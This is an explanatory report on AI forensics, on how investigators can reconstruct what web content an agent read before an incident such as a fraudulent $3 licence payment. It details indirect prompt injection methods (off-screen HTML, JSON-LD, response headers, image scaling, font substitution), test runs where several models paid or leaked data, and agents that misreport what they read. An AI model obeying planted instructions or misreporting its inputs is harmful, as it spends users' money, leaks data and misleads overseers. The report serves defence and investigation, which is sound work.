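# Reconstructing the web content an AI system read before an incident

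## The problem: finding out what an AI system had read

Many AI systems read the web while they work. For example, a chatbot may look up a news page to answer a question, or a coding assistant may open a library's documentation to find out why a program crashes. When one of these systems does harm, an investigator needs to know what text or images it received beforehand. This can be hard to find out because web pages change, some sites send different content to different visitors, and the system may have kept no copy. The work is part of AI forensics, a young field that investigates AI systems involved in crimes or failures. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, report that investigators often do not know which traces to look for and lack established methods for analyzing many of the traces they do find.

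### The licence-key page

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a fraudulent website posing as the documentation for requests-secure-v2, supposedly a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. The fraudsters filled the page with search terms. SC Media lists "Fix FatalError" among them, a phrase that a developer with a broken program, or the developer's coding assistant, might search for. This worked well enough that Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) shows the site among the top results for the library's documentation. The page claimed that developers needed a $3 licence key. They could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet, after which the page displayed a fake key.

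The fraudsters wrote part of the page for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment service. The model cannot open a web page itself, so it uses a component called the fetch tool, which requests the page and returns its content. That content then joins the model input, which is everything the model receives at one step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier steps and the tool results. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) call this input the context and define it as all the tokens available to the model for processing. Tokens are the short chunks in which a model handles text.

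The fetch tool sends the site's server an ordinary web request, a short message with the page's address and a few details about the program sending it, and the server sends back a response. For most pages the response is mainly HTML, which is text with marks that set out headings, paragraphs, links and so on. A page can also contain scripts, small programs that add or change content after the page arrives. A browser such as Chrome runs the scripts and draws the page that a person sees.

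The instructions to agents were in two places that a browser does not display. One was a block of JSON-LD, a format for structured notes to search engines, which presented the $3 key as the fix for a "MissingLicenseKeyException". The other was a block of HTML with similar instructions, which the page's styling pushed almost 10,000 pixels off the left edge of the screen. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to steer an AI system by planting instructions in content it reads, rather than submitting them to the model directly. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that such attacks exploit AI tools' routine intake of large amounts of untrusted web content. In early 2026, Unit 42 had found a script on a real site with instructions to sign the user up for a paid "pro plan".

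To see whether the trick worked, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it against the site with 26 language models. The test environment was sealed, with no real money and no spending limit. Four models paid: two of Google's (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and two of Meta's (Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct).

That finding concerns susceptibility under conditions that favored the attacker, and is not evidence that any agent outside the laboratory has paid the $3. The wallet had received money, but in larger sums, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier attacks. Human developers were also targets, since a desktop browser showed them the same payment options.

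Pages like this are becoming more common, though it is unclear how common they were to begin with. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found a 32% relative rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, using an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found a page with instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

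### A constructed incident

The following incident is constructed. It borrows the page that Zscaler found and invents the rest.

On a Tuesday afternoon a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program that uses requests-secure-v2 keeps failing. The agent has a search tool, a fetch tool and a company card. It searches, opens a documentation page, pays $3 for a licence key and enters the key in the program's settings. On Wednesday the bookkeeper asks about the charge. The developer opens the page in a browser and finds dull, harmless documentation, with no licence, no key and no price. (Here the story departs from the real page, which asked people for money as well.)

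Three dollars is a small sum, but this is an incident in the usual sense. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents as events involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm, and gives unauthorised purchases as an example.

The company calls in an investigator, who has to establish what the agent received on Tuesday. Looking at the page on Wednesday is little help. The owner may have removed the instructions overnight. They may still be there, positioned off-screen where the developer can't see them but a program that extracts the page's text will still pick them up. The site may show them only to AI agents. *A Whole New World* (2025) reports that agents present a much more uniform set of technical details than human visitors do, which could let a site recognise them. A script may have inserted the instructions after a delay,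 as Unit 42 saw on a real scam page. Or the agent may not have contacted the site on Tuesday, and instead read a copy that a search company had stored weeks earlier.

The demand for money may instead have come from another page, a note in the agent's memory, or a careless line in the developer's own request. Or perhaps nobody planted anything and the model made up the fee. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats this kind of case, harm without an attack, as a null hypothesis that an investigator should keep open.

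Each explanation requires a different fix. If the page carried a hidden instruction, the company can block the site and change how its fetch tool handles invisible text. Neither measure will help if the instruction is stored in the agent's memory, because it will remain there.

### What reconstruction means

Reconstructing the input means establishing from evidence which web content was in the model's input at each step up to the harmful act. It covers the exact text and images, in the form and order the model received them, and where and when the system obtained them.

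The definition includes "at each step" because an agent's input changes as it works. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and found that in long sessions the software replaces earlier material with a summary. A page that the model received in full may be reduced to a sentence or two by the time the agent acts. The definition also includes "in the form in which the model received them" because the model's version of a page can differ from the one on a person's screen. A reconstruction can be partial. If an investigator can prove only that the input contained a price and the name of an error, the reconstruction should include those two items and mark the rest as missing.

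Even when investigators suspect a single page, the rest of the AI system's input matters. Zscaler ran a second experiment with a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, whose hidden text presented the fake as the authoritative site. When the researchers also supplied the official DeBank site, none of the 26 models took the fake for genuine. GPT-5.4 did when it was given other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it was given only the fake page. The fake site was the same throughout, so an investigator who recovered it perfectly but didn't know what else each agent had read would struggle to explain why one believed it and another did not.

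Finding out what a system had read would be easy if every system stored its inputs. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, want operators to keep the full context in tamper-proof form because manipulated content may be gone after the incident. Current practice falls short of this. Gruber and Hilgert recovered detailed transcripts from OpenClaw, with messages, tool calls and results, but the software does not permanently store the exact input it assembles for the model.

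In this report, "reconstruction" means recovering the web content an AI system read before an incident. Ezell and colleagues use "incident reconstruction" to mean simulating the incident again with the same model and settings. They note that this simulation requires the complete model inputs, so it can begin only once the web content has been recovered.

### What the agent did, why, and whose fault it was

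Three other tasks are easy to confuse with reconstruction, partly because the same investigator often does all of them from the same files.

A list of the agent's actions is usually the easiest record to get. For the licence-key incident, it would show a search, a fetch, a payment and a change to a settings file, each with a time. If the log also keeps what each tool returned, it already contains much of the reconstruction. If it keeps only the calls, it proves that the agent opened the page shortly before it paid but doesn't record what the page contained.

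Finding the cause is a different sort of problem, and some notation makes the difference plain. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, write a model's output as

Y = g(S ‖ C), with C = {C₁, C₂, …, C_c}

where g is the model, S the user's instruction, C the set of texts in the context, and ‖ means joining them end to end. Their task is to take C and a harmful output Y and find the texts in C that contributed most to Y. The method uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly one token bears on another. It averages only the highest weights in each text, repeats this over random subsets of the context, and pools the scores. On HotpotQA, a standard set of questions, it traced planted instructions with precision and recall of 0.95 each, against 0.80 for an earlier method. These are good numbers, but C goes in at the start as a known quantity. For the investigator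 of the $3 payment, C is what is missing.

Finding a planted instruction in C does not settle the cause either. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a collection of annotated agent runs for testing attribution methods, includes one in which the agent finished its task despite an injected instruction in a tool's output. In another run, the main cause of a leak was an instruction in the agent's lasting memory, and the tool operations in between only carried it out. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* works through a case in which the obvious explanation was an entry in the document store that a firm's AI system consulted, but the entry alone did not reproduce the behaviour. The model's provider, who could examine the training data, traced the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator without access to the model could show that the harmful behaviour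 was systematic, but not whether the cause was in the model or the input.

Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete reconstruction of an agent's inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation of why it acted. When they repeated identical actions and kept conditions as constant as they could, OpenClaw left different traces from one run to the next.

Assigning blame is harder still. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that whoever started an agent may have caused the incident, but that the fault may equally lie in the input data, a malicious tool or how someone deployed the agent. In the constructed case, people could agree on every word the model received and still disagree about who should bear the $3, because the fraudster wrote the instruction, the company gave an agent a payment card, and the agent's maker shipped a fetch tool that passes on text no human visitor can see.

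### Four kinds of evidence and two ways to fail

The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, may have logs that contain all or part of the model input. (*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record from the use of an AI system, from full model inputs to timestamps and error codes.) An investigator can also re-fetch the page, meaning request it again after the incident, and compare the results of several re-fetches. Web archives, search engines and other outside parties may hold copies of the page from around the right time. The model's output may also contain traces of what it read, for instance if the agent mentioned a "MissingLicenseKeyException" on Tuesday and no such error exists in the developer's program.

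An investigator can fail by reporting the wrong content. If they save Wednesday's page and record it as the page the agent read, they will conclude that the model invented the fee. The company may then replace the model, leave the fetch tool unchanged, and pay another $3 the next time an agent visits such a site.

The other failure is to report the right content without evidence for it. Suppose the investigator remembers the Zscaler article, assumes that the same off-screen block was on the page on Tuesday, and is correct. Nothing in the file connects that block with this agent's input. The bank deciding on a refund cannot tell that the guess is correct and has no reason to accept it.

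## The versions of a page between the server and the model

When the developer in the constructed incident opened the documentation page on Wednesday, the browser displayed it as an image, whereas the agent had worked from text. Software produces both versions from what the site's server sends, but it prepares them differently, dropping some words and sometimes adding others. The finding "The page contained a demand for money" is therefore too vague to act on, and the investigator has to say which version contained it.

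### One page, six items

Here is a small invented page with six items, all harmless.

```html
<p>A licence key costs $3.</p>
<!-- Keys last one year. -->
<div style="display:none">Keys work on one machine.</div>
<p style="color:white; background:white">Keys are not refundable.</p>
<img src="key.png" alt="A brass key">
<p id="late"></p>
<script>
  document.getElementById("late").textContent = "Offer ends Friday.";
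</script>
```

The price is visible text. Below it is an HTML comment, a note web developers leave for one another in the code. The style `display:none` removes a block from the layout in a browser. The sentence about refunds is white on a white background. The `alt` text describes the image for people who cannot see it. The script puts a sentence into the empty paragraph above it.

Suppose a fetch tool requests this page at an old address. The *served response* is the bytes a server sends in answer to one request. It consists of a status code (whether the request succeeded), headers (short labelled lines about the response) and usually a body, which here is the HTML. Because the page has moved, the server first sends a redirect, a response that gives the new address in a header and contains none of the six items. The tool then requests the new address and gets the HTML. The *response as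 received* is what the tool holds after following the redirects.

A browser turns that response into the *rendered page* by running the scripts and applying the styles. It keeps the result in memory as a tree of elements called the DOM. "Offer ends Friday.", previously only part of a script, is now a sentence on the page. The comment, the `display:none` block and the white sentence are still in the tree. Scripts can keep changing the tree while the page is open, so the rendered page can differ from one moment to the next.

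The browser draws the *picture on the screen* from the tree, for a window of a given size. The picture shows the price, the brass key and the Friday offer. The white sentence appears as a blank line, and the image description appears only if the image fails to load.

Many fetch tools never draw a picture. They pass the HTML through an extractor, a program that keeps the words and discards the code, and its output is the *extracted text*. A simple extractor, working on the response as received, produces three lines:

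> A licence key costs $3.
> Keys work on one machine.
> Keys are not refundable.

The price is the only thing in both the picture the developer sees and the extracted text the agent gets. The picture also includes an offer, and the text includes a warning about refunds.

The last version is the part of the *model input* that comes from the page. Fetch tools often shorten the extracted text before passing it to the model. With a limit of 60 characters, counting each line break as one, the text above would stop at "Keys are n".

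| Item | Response (after the redirect) | Rendered page | Picture on the screen | Extracted text | Model input (60 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HTML comment | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| `display:none` block | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| White text on white | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | First 10 characters |
| Image description | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
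| Line inserted by a script | Only inside the script | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last two columns depend on the tool. A tool that extracts text from the rendered page will include the Friday offer. One that converts HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, may well keep the image description, because Markdown has a notation for it. A tool that passes on the raw HTML gives the model all six items, with the Friday offer as code.

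### What the fetch tool receives

The most detailed measurements of commercial fetch tools come from Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. They ran two websites, put unguessable codes in the pages, logged every request, and asked AI services to quote the codes back. Most of the tests covered the tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to developers, and ran between September and November 2026.

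AI web tools differed in how they handled redirects. When a page redirected forever, OpenAI's tool followed one redirect, Anthropic's followed nine, and xAI's made 57 to 77 requests, many of them at the same time. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), one developer's inspection of Anthropic's coding assistant, reports that the assistant's fetch tool automatically followed redirects within the same host, whereas an ordinary browser also follows them to other hosts. An investigator who clicks the link in the agent's log could therefore land on a page that the agent never reached.

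What a server returns can also depend on the format the client requests. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude Code requests Markdown in preference to HTML, and that a server that supports this can return Markdown directly. Site owners have a reason to offer it, since Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reports token savings of up to 80%. But the investigator's browser will request and receive HTML, so the same address can yield two documents even when no one intends to deceive. Whether their wording matches depends on how the site produces the Markdown.

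A saved copy of a page's HTML leaves out the response headers, which browsers do not display but which can also contain instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrasings of planted instructions and added results from two services that scan the internet for servers. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 instructions. About half, 7,887, were in response headers, most of them in a non-standard header called X-AI.

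A tool can also receive a complete response and not pass its content to the model. OpenAI's tool downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files from sites run by Chen and colleagues, then reported each as an unsupported type. They then served the same 2 KB text under five type labels. The tool used the text when the header labelled it as HTML or plain text, and refused it when the label was Markdown, XML or CSV. The website's log would record a successful delivery in every case.

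### Text that a person cannot see

One tempting inference runs: a person cannot see it, so the model did not read it. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, provides a counterexample. In September 2026 Adrian Saxton briefly published a fake council page about bin collections, with six instructions for AI assistants, and then asked a home-built system of AI agents about the bins. The instructions were in an HTML comment, a `display:none` block, white text on white, an image description, a one-pixel element and a visible note. (So five of the six were out of sight.)

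The extractor dropped the comment and the image description. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, because an extractor of this kind keeps the words in each element without applying the styles that would hide them. Saxton asked the question by three routes. Each time, the system answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. The list is good evidence that the model read them, since it can hardly list instructions it never received. This was one person's small test, with one page and one home system, so it shows that invisible text can get through but not how often it does.

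Hidden text on a page does not always reach the model. In *can ai assistants actually read your documentation*, the security company Arcjet put one marker in plain HTML and another under `display:none`. Microsoft's Copilot consistently reported the plain marker and never the hidden one. Arcjet suspects that Copilot applies the page's styles before reading, though a filter that deletes anything marked `display:none` would produce the same result. The test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) has an optional cleaning step of this sort, which neutralises hidden and off-screen elements and removes zero-width characters.

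HTML comments, too, may or may not reach the model. Saxton's extractor removed the comment, but *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes earlier work on AI agents in which comments were absent from the displayed page but remained in the raw text given to the model. To find out what happened in a particular case, an investigator needs the same version of the extractor that the agent used, with the same settings.

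Of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found on real sites, 4,608 were in ordinary HTML elements. When they opened the pages in a browser in January 2026, only 236 of these were visible. Another 2,703 were present but concealed, and most of the rest had disappeared since the original crawl. The most common methods of concealment were low contrast (2,397 cases), covering the text with another element (1,860) and placing it outside the visible part of the page (1,802). Many instructions combined several methods. Just 281 used `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, so a filter that looks only for those two styles would catch about a tenth of the concealed instructions.

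The contrast figure needs some caution because Khodayari and colleagues counted text as concealed when its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility standard for comfortable reading. Text slightly below that ratio is faint, but many people can read it.

They also tested whether the form of a page affects how often models follow an instruction planted in it. They took 100 pages, each with a different planted instruction, and gave every page to 13 models in four forms to summarise, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain extracted text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the raw response including headers.

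Their explanation is that HTML shows the model where a sentence came from. If the sentence sits in a block marked as hidden, the marking serves as a warning, and extraction removes it while keeping the sentence. However, the low rates for longer forms are partly an artefact, because about 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw-response runs ended in errors when the input was too long for some of the models. The plain-text rate may also be too low. If the sample included instructions from headers or comments, the extracted text would not have contained them. The task was also only a summary, with no tools to misuse. Even so, the results give investigators a reason to test the exact form that the agent received. If the agent got plain text and an investigator tests the original HTML, the model may ignore an instruction that the agent followed.

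If the investigator has the HTML but doesn't know where to look, comparing versions of the page can help. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that extracts a document's text, runs OCR on an image of the rendered document, and compares the results. Words that appear only in the extracted text may be hidden. The tool took about 44 seconds per document on 119 real HTML and PDF documents, which is slow for screening the web but fast enough for an investigation.

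### Text that the page contains and the model never gets

Finding text on a page also doesn't show that the model read it. Chen and colleagues tested this with five versions of a page. One version had codes as ordinary text in plain HTML, and the services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all returned them. Two versions had codes scrambled inside scripts, so only a program that ran the scripts could recover them. None of the services recovered these codes, and none requested the separate script file that one of these versions needed.

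In the remaining two versions, the codes were in the page's source as readable text inside script tags. One version held them in a block of data that a script copied onto the page, and the other held them in JSON-LD, a format for describing a page to search engines. No service returned these codes either, even though they were in the source. Chen and colleagues infer that the tools delete everything inside script tags before the model gets the page, but they could observe only requests and answers.

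The licence-key page had instructions both in JSON-LD and in an off-screen HTML block. If the agent in the constructed incident used one of these three fetch tools, the JSON-LD block probably never reached the model, but the off-screen block very likely did. An investigator who found the JSON-LD first and stopped looking would blame the wrong text, and filtering out JSON-LD in response would not fix the problem.

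A coding agent may bypass its own fetch tool, though. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons*, the results of an independent testing project, records that GitHub Copilot sometimes downloaded pages with curl, a command-line program that retrieves the response exactly as served. That download contains the full source, including any JSON-LD.

It is fairly clear that the large providers' fetch tools do not currently run scripts. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, agrees with the measurements, stating that the tool does not support pages that build their content with JavaScript, the usual language for scripts. Agent Ecosystem Testing reports the same for Cursor, a popular coding tool. The request can mislead an investigator about this. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's tool ran no scripts, even though it identified itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. A site owner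 who saw that browser name in the server's log would reasonably assume that the visitor had seen the finished page.

Other agents do run scripts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose first fetch tool made simple web requests and failed on modern documentation sites, which often build their pages with scripts. Its developers replaced the tool with one that loads each page in a browser engine before extracting the text. The text this agent extracts would include the Friday offer in the example page, unlike the text from any of the three commercial tools that Chen and colleagues tested.

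### The page, an excerpt or a summary

Even text that survives extraction may not reach the model, because models can take only limited input and providers charge by the token. The simplest way to reduce the input is to cut the text off. On pages of 1 MB and 2 MB, xAI's service returned only the codes in the first half megabyte, although the server had sent the whole page each time. Anthropic lets developers set an approximate token limit, and its tool cuts off the text beyond that.

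The position of a cut can matter more than its size. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports a case where a 5,000-token limit ended the text in the middle of a link. The site's navigation menu had used the whole limit, so none of the tutorial below it reached the model. This kind of cut leaves a planted instruction near the top of a page intact but can remove a correction or disclaimer at the bottom.

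The measured limits have also changed over time. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that Anthropic's tool stopped by default at about 20,700 characters, or about 100 KB of rendered content. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, the basic version of the tool returned every code on pages of up to 2 MB, and the input reached about 760,000 tokens. The two projects used different pages and models, and Anthropic may have changed the tool between the tests. An investigator needs to check which version was in use before applying a limit from either project to an incident on another date.

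A model's own account of what it received is unreliable. Claude reported that one fetched page had 13,700 characters in one run and 14,200 in another, but the tester's script measured 25,925. In another of the project's tests, it attributed missing text to JavaScript when the cause was a length limit. Agents in Windsurf, another coding tool, often reported having read a whole document but then failed to write it out when asked.

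Some systems select passages instead of cutting at a fixed point. The one in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* divides pages into passages of fixed size, scores them against the user's question, and gives the model only the top 3, 5 or 10. GitHub Copilot's fetch tool returns excerpts in order of relevance and marks where it has left text out. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that it occasionally put the excerpts back together in the wrong order. Reordering can change the meaning, for instance when "this applies only to version 1" ends up beneath the instructions for version 2. Windsurf's tool first gives the model a list of sections with short summaries that the site did not serve. The model then opens sections one at a time, and in long documents it often opened only a few.

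OpenAI's tool may do something similar. Chen and colleagues found that it returned every code on a 2 MB page while its token count stayed within a broad band, so its model probably did not receive the entire page as input. Agent Ecosystem Testing notes that one of OpenAI's interfaces gives the model commands to open a page and find text in it, which would be consistent with that result. OpenAI has not documented this processing.

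Anthropic also offers developers dynamic filtering, in which Claude writes a short program to pick out the relevant parts of a page. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude then reads the program's output instead of the fetched page. This can save tokens on long pages, but when Chen and colleagues tried it on 8 KB pages, the input grew 8 to 22 times. The program is worth recovering along with the page, because without it nobody can tell which lines were passed to Claude.

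The biggest change comes when a second model reads the page and returns an answer, as normally happens in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude doesn't see the full text of most pages. It supplies a question, a separate model call answers it from the page, and Claude gets that answer, which may omit anything Claude didn't ask about.

Such a system has two model inputs, so investigators need to establish what each model read. Suppose the agent in the constructed incident worked this way and asked how to fix a FatalError. The model that read the page would have received the off-screen block. The model that made the payment might have received only a sentence recommending a $3 licence key, with no sign that the advice came from text hidden from visitors. A record of the second input alone would make it look as if the documentation had openly asked for money.

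| Tool | Runs page scripts? | What the model gets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer interface | No | Text from HTML, plain text, JSON and PDF; probably not a long page all at once | Chen and colleagues |
| Anthropic, developer interface | No | Extracted text up to an optional limit, or the output of a filtering program | Chen and colleagues; Anthropic |
| xAI, developer interface | No | Text from the first 0.5 MB | Chen and colleagues |
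| Claude Code | Not documented | For most pages, an answer written by a separate model call | Anthropic |
| GitHub Copilot | Not established | Ranked excerpts, or the raw source through curl | Agent Ecosystem Testing |
| Cursor | No | Filtered page content, with the amount depending on the method | Agent Ecosystem Testing |
| Windsurf | Not established; script-built pages gave little or no prose | Section summaries, then sections on request | Agent Ecosystem Testing |
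| Browser-based terminal agent | Yes | Markdown, up to 50,000 characters | *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* |

Several of the tools also reuse stored copies of pages, so a page may be older than the request for it.

### Agents that read the picture

Some agents work from screenshots of a browser window, alone or together with text. A screenshot of the example page would show the price, the brass key and the Friday offer, which the developer also sees. Screenshots leave out comments, `display:none` blocks and white text on a white background, but they include words inside images, which an HTML extractor misses. Their content also depends on the size of the window, since text below the bottom edge does not appear until the agent scrolls.

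AI systems often shrink large images before the model processes them, so the model may not see what a person would have seen in the agent's screenshot. Small print may become unreadable, and hidden text can appear. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated images that looked harmless at full size but revealed an instruction when a system scaled them down. The security company's attack worked on several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, where it led to the theft of user data. SecurityWeek points out that the victim may never see the smaller image, especially when using a command-line tool.

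Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how strongly the effect depends on image size. They made 300 images containing instructions and showed them to four commercial models, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then in smaller versions. They counted a success when the model reported the instruction at the smaller size but not at 512 pixels. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

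Zhao and colleagues chose a thumbnail width of 64 pixels as a stress test, without assuming that real systems shrink images so far. Their criterion also concerns what models report, so it doesn't establish that a person would miss the text at full size. When they placed the images on web pages and tested two agents on them, the agents noticed the hidden instruction more often than in the baseline condition (67.67% against 37.33% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 30.33% against 12.67% for GPT-4o). The agents rarely acted on it, with harmful actions in about 4% of cases, compared with baselines of roughly 2%.

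The model receives a reduced version of the image, so an investigator needs the original file, the dimensions to which the system reduced it, and the method of reduction. If the dimensions or method are missing, comparing the image at different sizes may still help. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares the full image with nine reduced versions and flags text that appears consistently in the small ones but not in the large one. It flagged 28 of 70 attack images and none of 70 clean ones. A flag is therefore informative, but because the detector missed most of the attacks, the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an image is clean.

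Fonts cause a different mismatch. Text in a web page is a series of character codes, and a font supplies the shape that the browser draws for each code. Normally the code for A produces the shape of an A. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) examines fonts that draw the shape of a different character, so that the displayed text differs from the underlying codes. A model given extracted text receives the codes, while a person, or an agent working from screenshots, sees the shapes. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used such fonts in research papers submitted to AI reviewers. The models could read an instruction where a human reader saw something like a copyright notice.

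The security company LayerX describes the same mismatch in reverse. An assistant that reads the HTML finds harmless text, while the user sees something dangerous on the screen and may act on it because the assistant has called the page safe. An accurate copy of the model's input then contains nothing suspicious, and neither does the HTML file. The investigator also needs the font, which browsers usually download as a separate file, sometimes from another server. If nobody saved the font, the HTML alone will not show what the user saw.

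## What the operator's logs keep, and for how long

How much of a page reaches the model depends on the fetch tool, its version and its settings. An investigator can spend days working this out by experiment, or can look it up if the logs record it. The operator, or a software supplier the operator did not ask about logging, decided what the logs would record long before the incident.

### A sufficient record

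A record is sufficient if an investigator can establish from it alone which web content was in the model input at each step, and where that content came from. For one fetch in the constructed incident, it might look like this:

```
Request sent       Tuesday 14:02:11 UTC
                   full address and all headers
Response received  14:02:12, status 200
                   headers and body, 41,208 bytes, saved as file R
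Next model input   14:02:13, 9,412 tokens, saved as file M
Software           agent 3.1.0, extractor 0.8.2, limit 60,000 characters
Model              exact version, temperature, random seed
```

If file M, the model input, is missing, the investigator can still find the off-screen block in R but cannot show that it reached the model, because a length limit or a second model may have removed it. The investigator also cannot rule out the developer's request, the search results or any note from the agent's memory as the cause, because these were in M and are not in R.

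If R is missing instead, the investigator has the text of the $3 demand but cannot tell how it looked on the page. Extraction discards the styling, so text placed 10,000 pixels off the screen looks the same as text in the middle of the screen. The company then cannot tell whether the demand was a trap for AI agents or the product's openly stated price for everybody.

A server can vary its response depending on the request. If the logs don't keep the request headers, investigators can't send the same request again, and a harmless response to a later request is weak evidence of what the AI system read.

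A log without times may still show that the agent read the page before it paid, if the steps are in order. But the investigator cannot match those steps with anything outside the log, such as the card statement or an archived copy of the page from Monday. If the log doesn't record software versions, tests after the incident may use the wrong ones. Only four of the 26 models that Zscaler tried made the payment, so a test on a different model could easily fail to reproduce the payment even if the page caused it.

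Some of these items can be reconstructed from others. An ordinary extractor gives the same output every time, so an investigator with R, the extractor's version and its settings can reproduce the page's text. This fails when a second model read the page and wrote an answer for the agent, because a model may word its answer differently on each run. An operator who can store only one item should therefore store the model input (both inputs, where there are two models), and an operator who can store another should add the response.

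### What developers should report and retain

Ezell and colleagues base their list of evidence on the causes an investigator has to tell apart. System causes include the model's training and the code around it. Contextual causes are the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. The third kind is what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an input. A page with planted instructions (a contextual cause) and a fetch tool that passes on hidden text (a system cause) may both have contributed to the same $3 payment.

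They then separate what belongs in an incident report from the more sensitive material that developers and deployers should keep and hand over on request.

| | In the incident report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or parts that reveal nothing about the user | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, links to public documentation, temperature and random seed | Change logs for the model and the code around it |
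| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do, what access it needs | What the tool returned, any errors, and its state before, during and after use |

For web content, the most useful words in the table are "every other component". If the log holds the fetch tool's output, the output of any filter and the final model input, an investigator can find which component removed a sentence or added one that no server had sent. Errors are also useful. Ezell and colleagues mention paywalls and bot-detection systems, either of which can leave an agent with a different page from the one its user would see.

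Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep "a description" of the information a tool gave the agent, which is too weak for this purpose. "Documentation page for requests-secure-v2" would accurately describe the licence-key page but omit the only sentence that matters. An operator should instead keep complete inputs and outputs, which they also request. They also point out that logs made from browser snapshots may not show what the user or agent agreed to in an earlier session.

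Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their worked example. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Researchers reported the problem and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues tried to find the cause from the public advisories, which describe what happened.

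Ezell and colleagues could explain little of the incident. They could tell that the software around the model had failed to catch the malicious input and the harmful output, but that software's design is not public. They knew that the instructions came by email, but little about which wordings would work. The model may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or recognised that they were not and obeyed anyway, and these two errors call for different remedies. To tell which error occurred, Ezell and colleagues say, investigators would need the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any record of the model's reasoning. They would also need the change logs for Microsoft's defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

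Microsoft may well have all of this. EchoLeak is evidence about what outsiders can learn, which is usually little, because the best-known public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues say these databases contain no activity logs.

### What OpenClaw leaves on the disk

The best source on what an agent stores in an ordinary installation is Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw. They read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might save data, installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, and took an image of the disk. Then they carried out one action, took another image, and compared the two to find files that had appeared, disappeared, changed or moved. They repeated this for installation, setup and various conversations with the agent, filtering out changes that the operating system makes by itself.

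The session transcripts were the most detailed files. When the agent uses a tool, the transcript records the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. A later entry with the same identifier holds the tool's output, the time and an error flag. Deleting a session doesn't erase its transcript, because OpenClaw only renames the file and removes it from an index.

Gruber and Hilgert describe this for tools in general, not for fetched web pages specifically. If a fetch works like any other tool call, the transcript should contain the text that the fetch tool returned, which would be most of the answer for the licence-key incident. This is an inference, so anyone relying on it should test it on the installed version with a harmless page. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine network traffic or the computer's main memory, so their study does not cover the raw response behind the text.

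Runtime logs disappear much sooner. OpenClaw writes them to a temporary folder, typically one file per day. When the logging component starts up or its settings change, OpenClaw deletes files more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts the agent on Thursday to see whether it still works may delete Tuesday's log. The loss matters because these logs record the start and end of each tool call independently of the transcript, and in the tests they also listed the tools available to the model.

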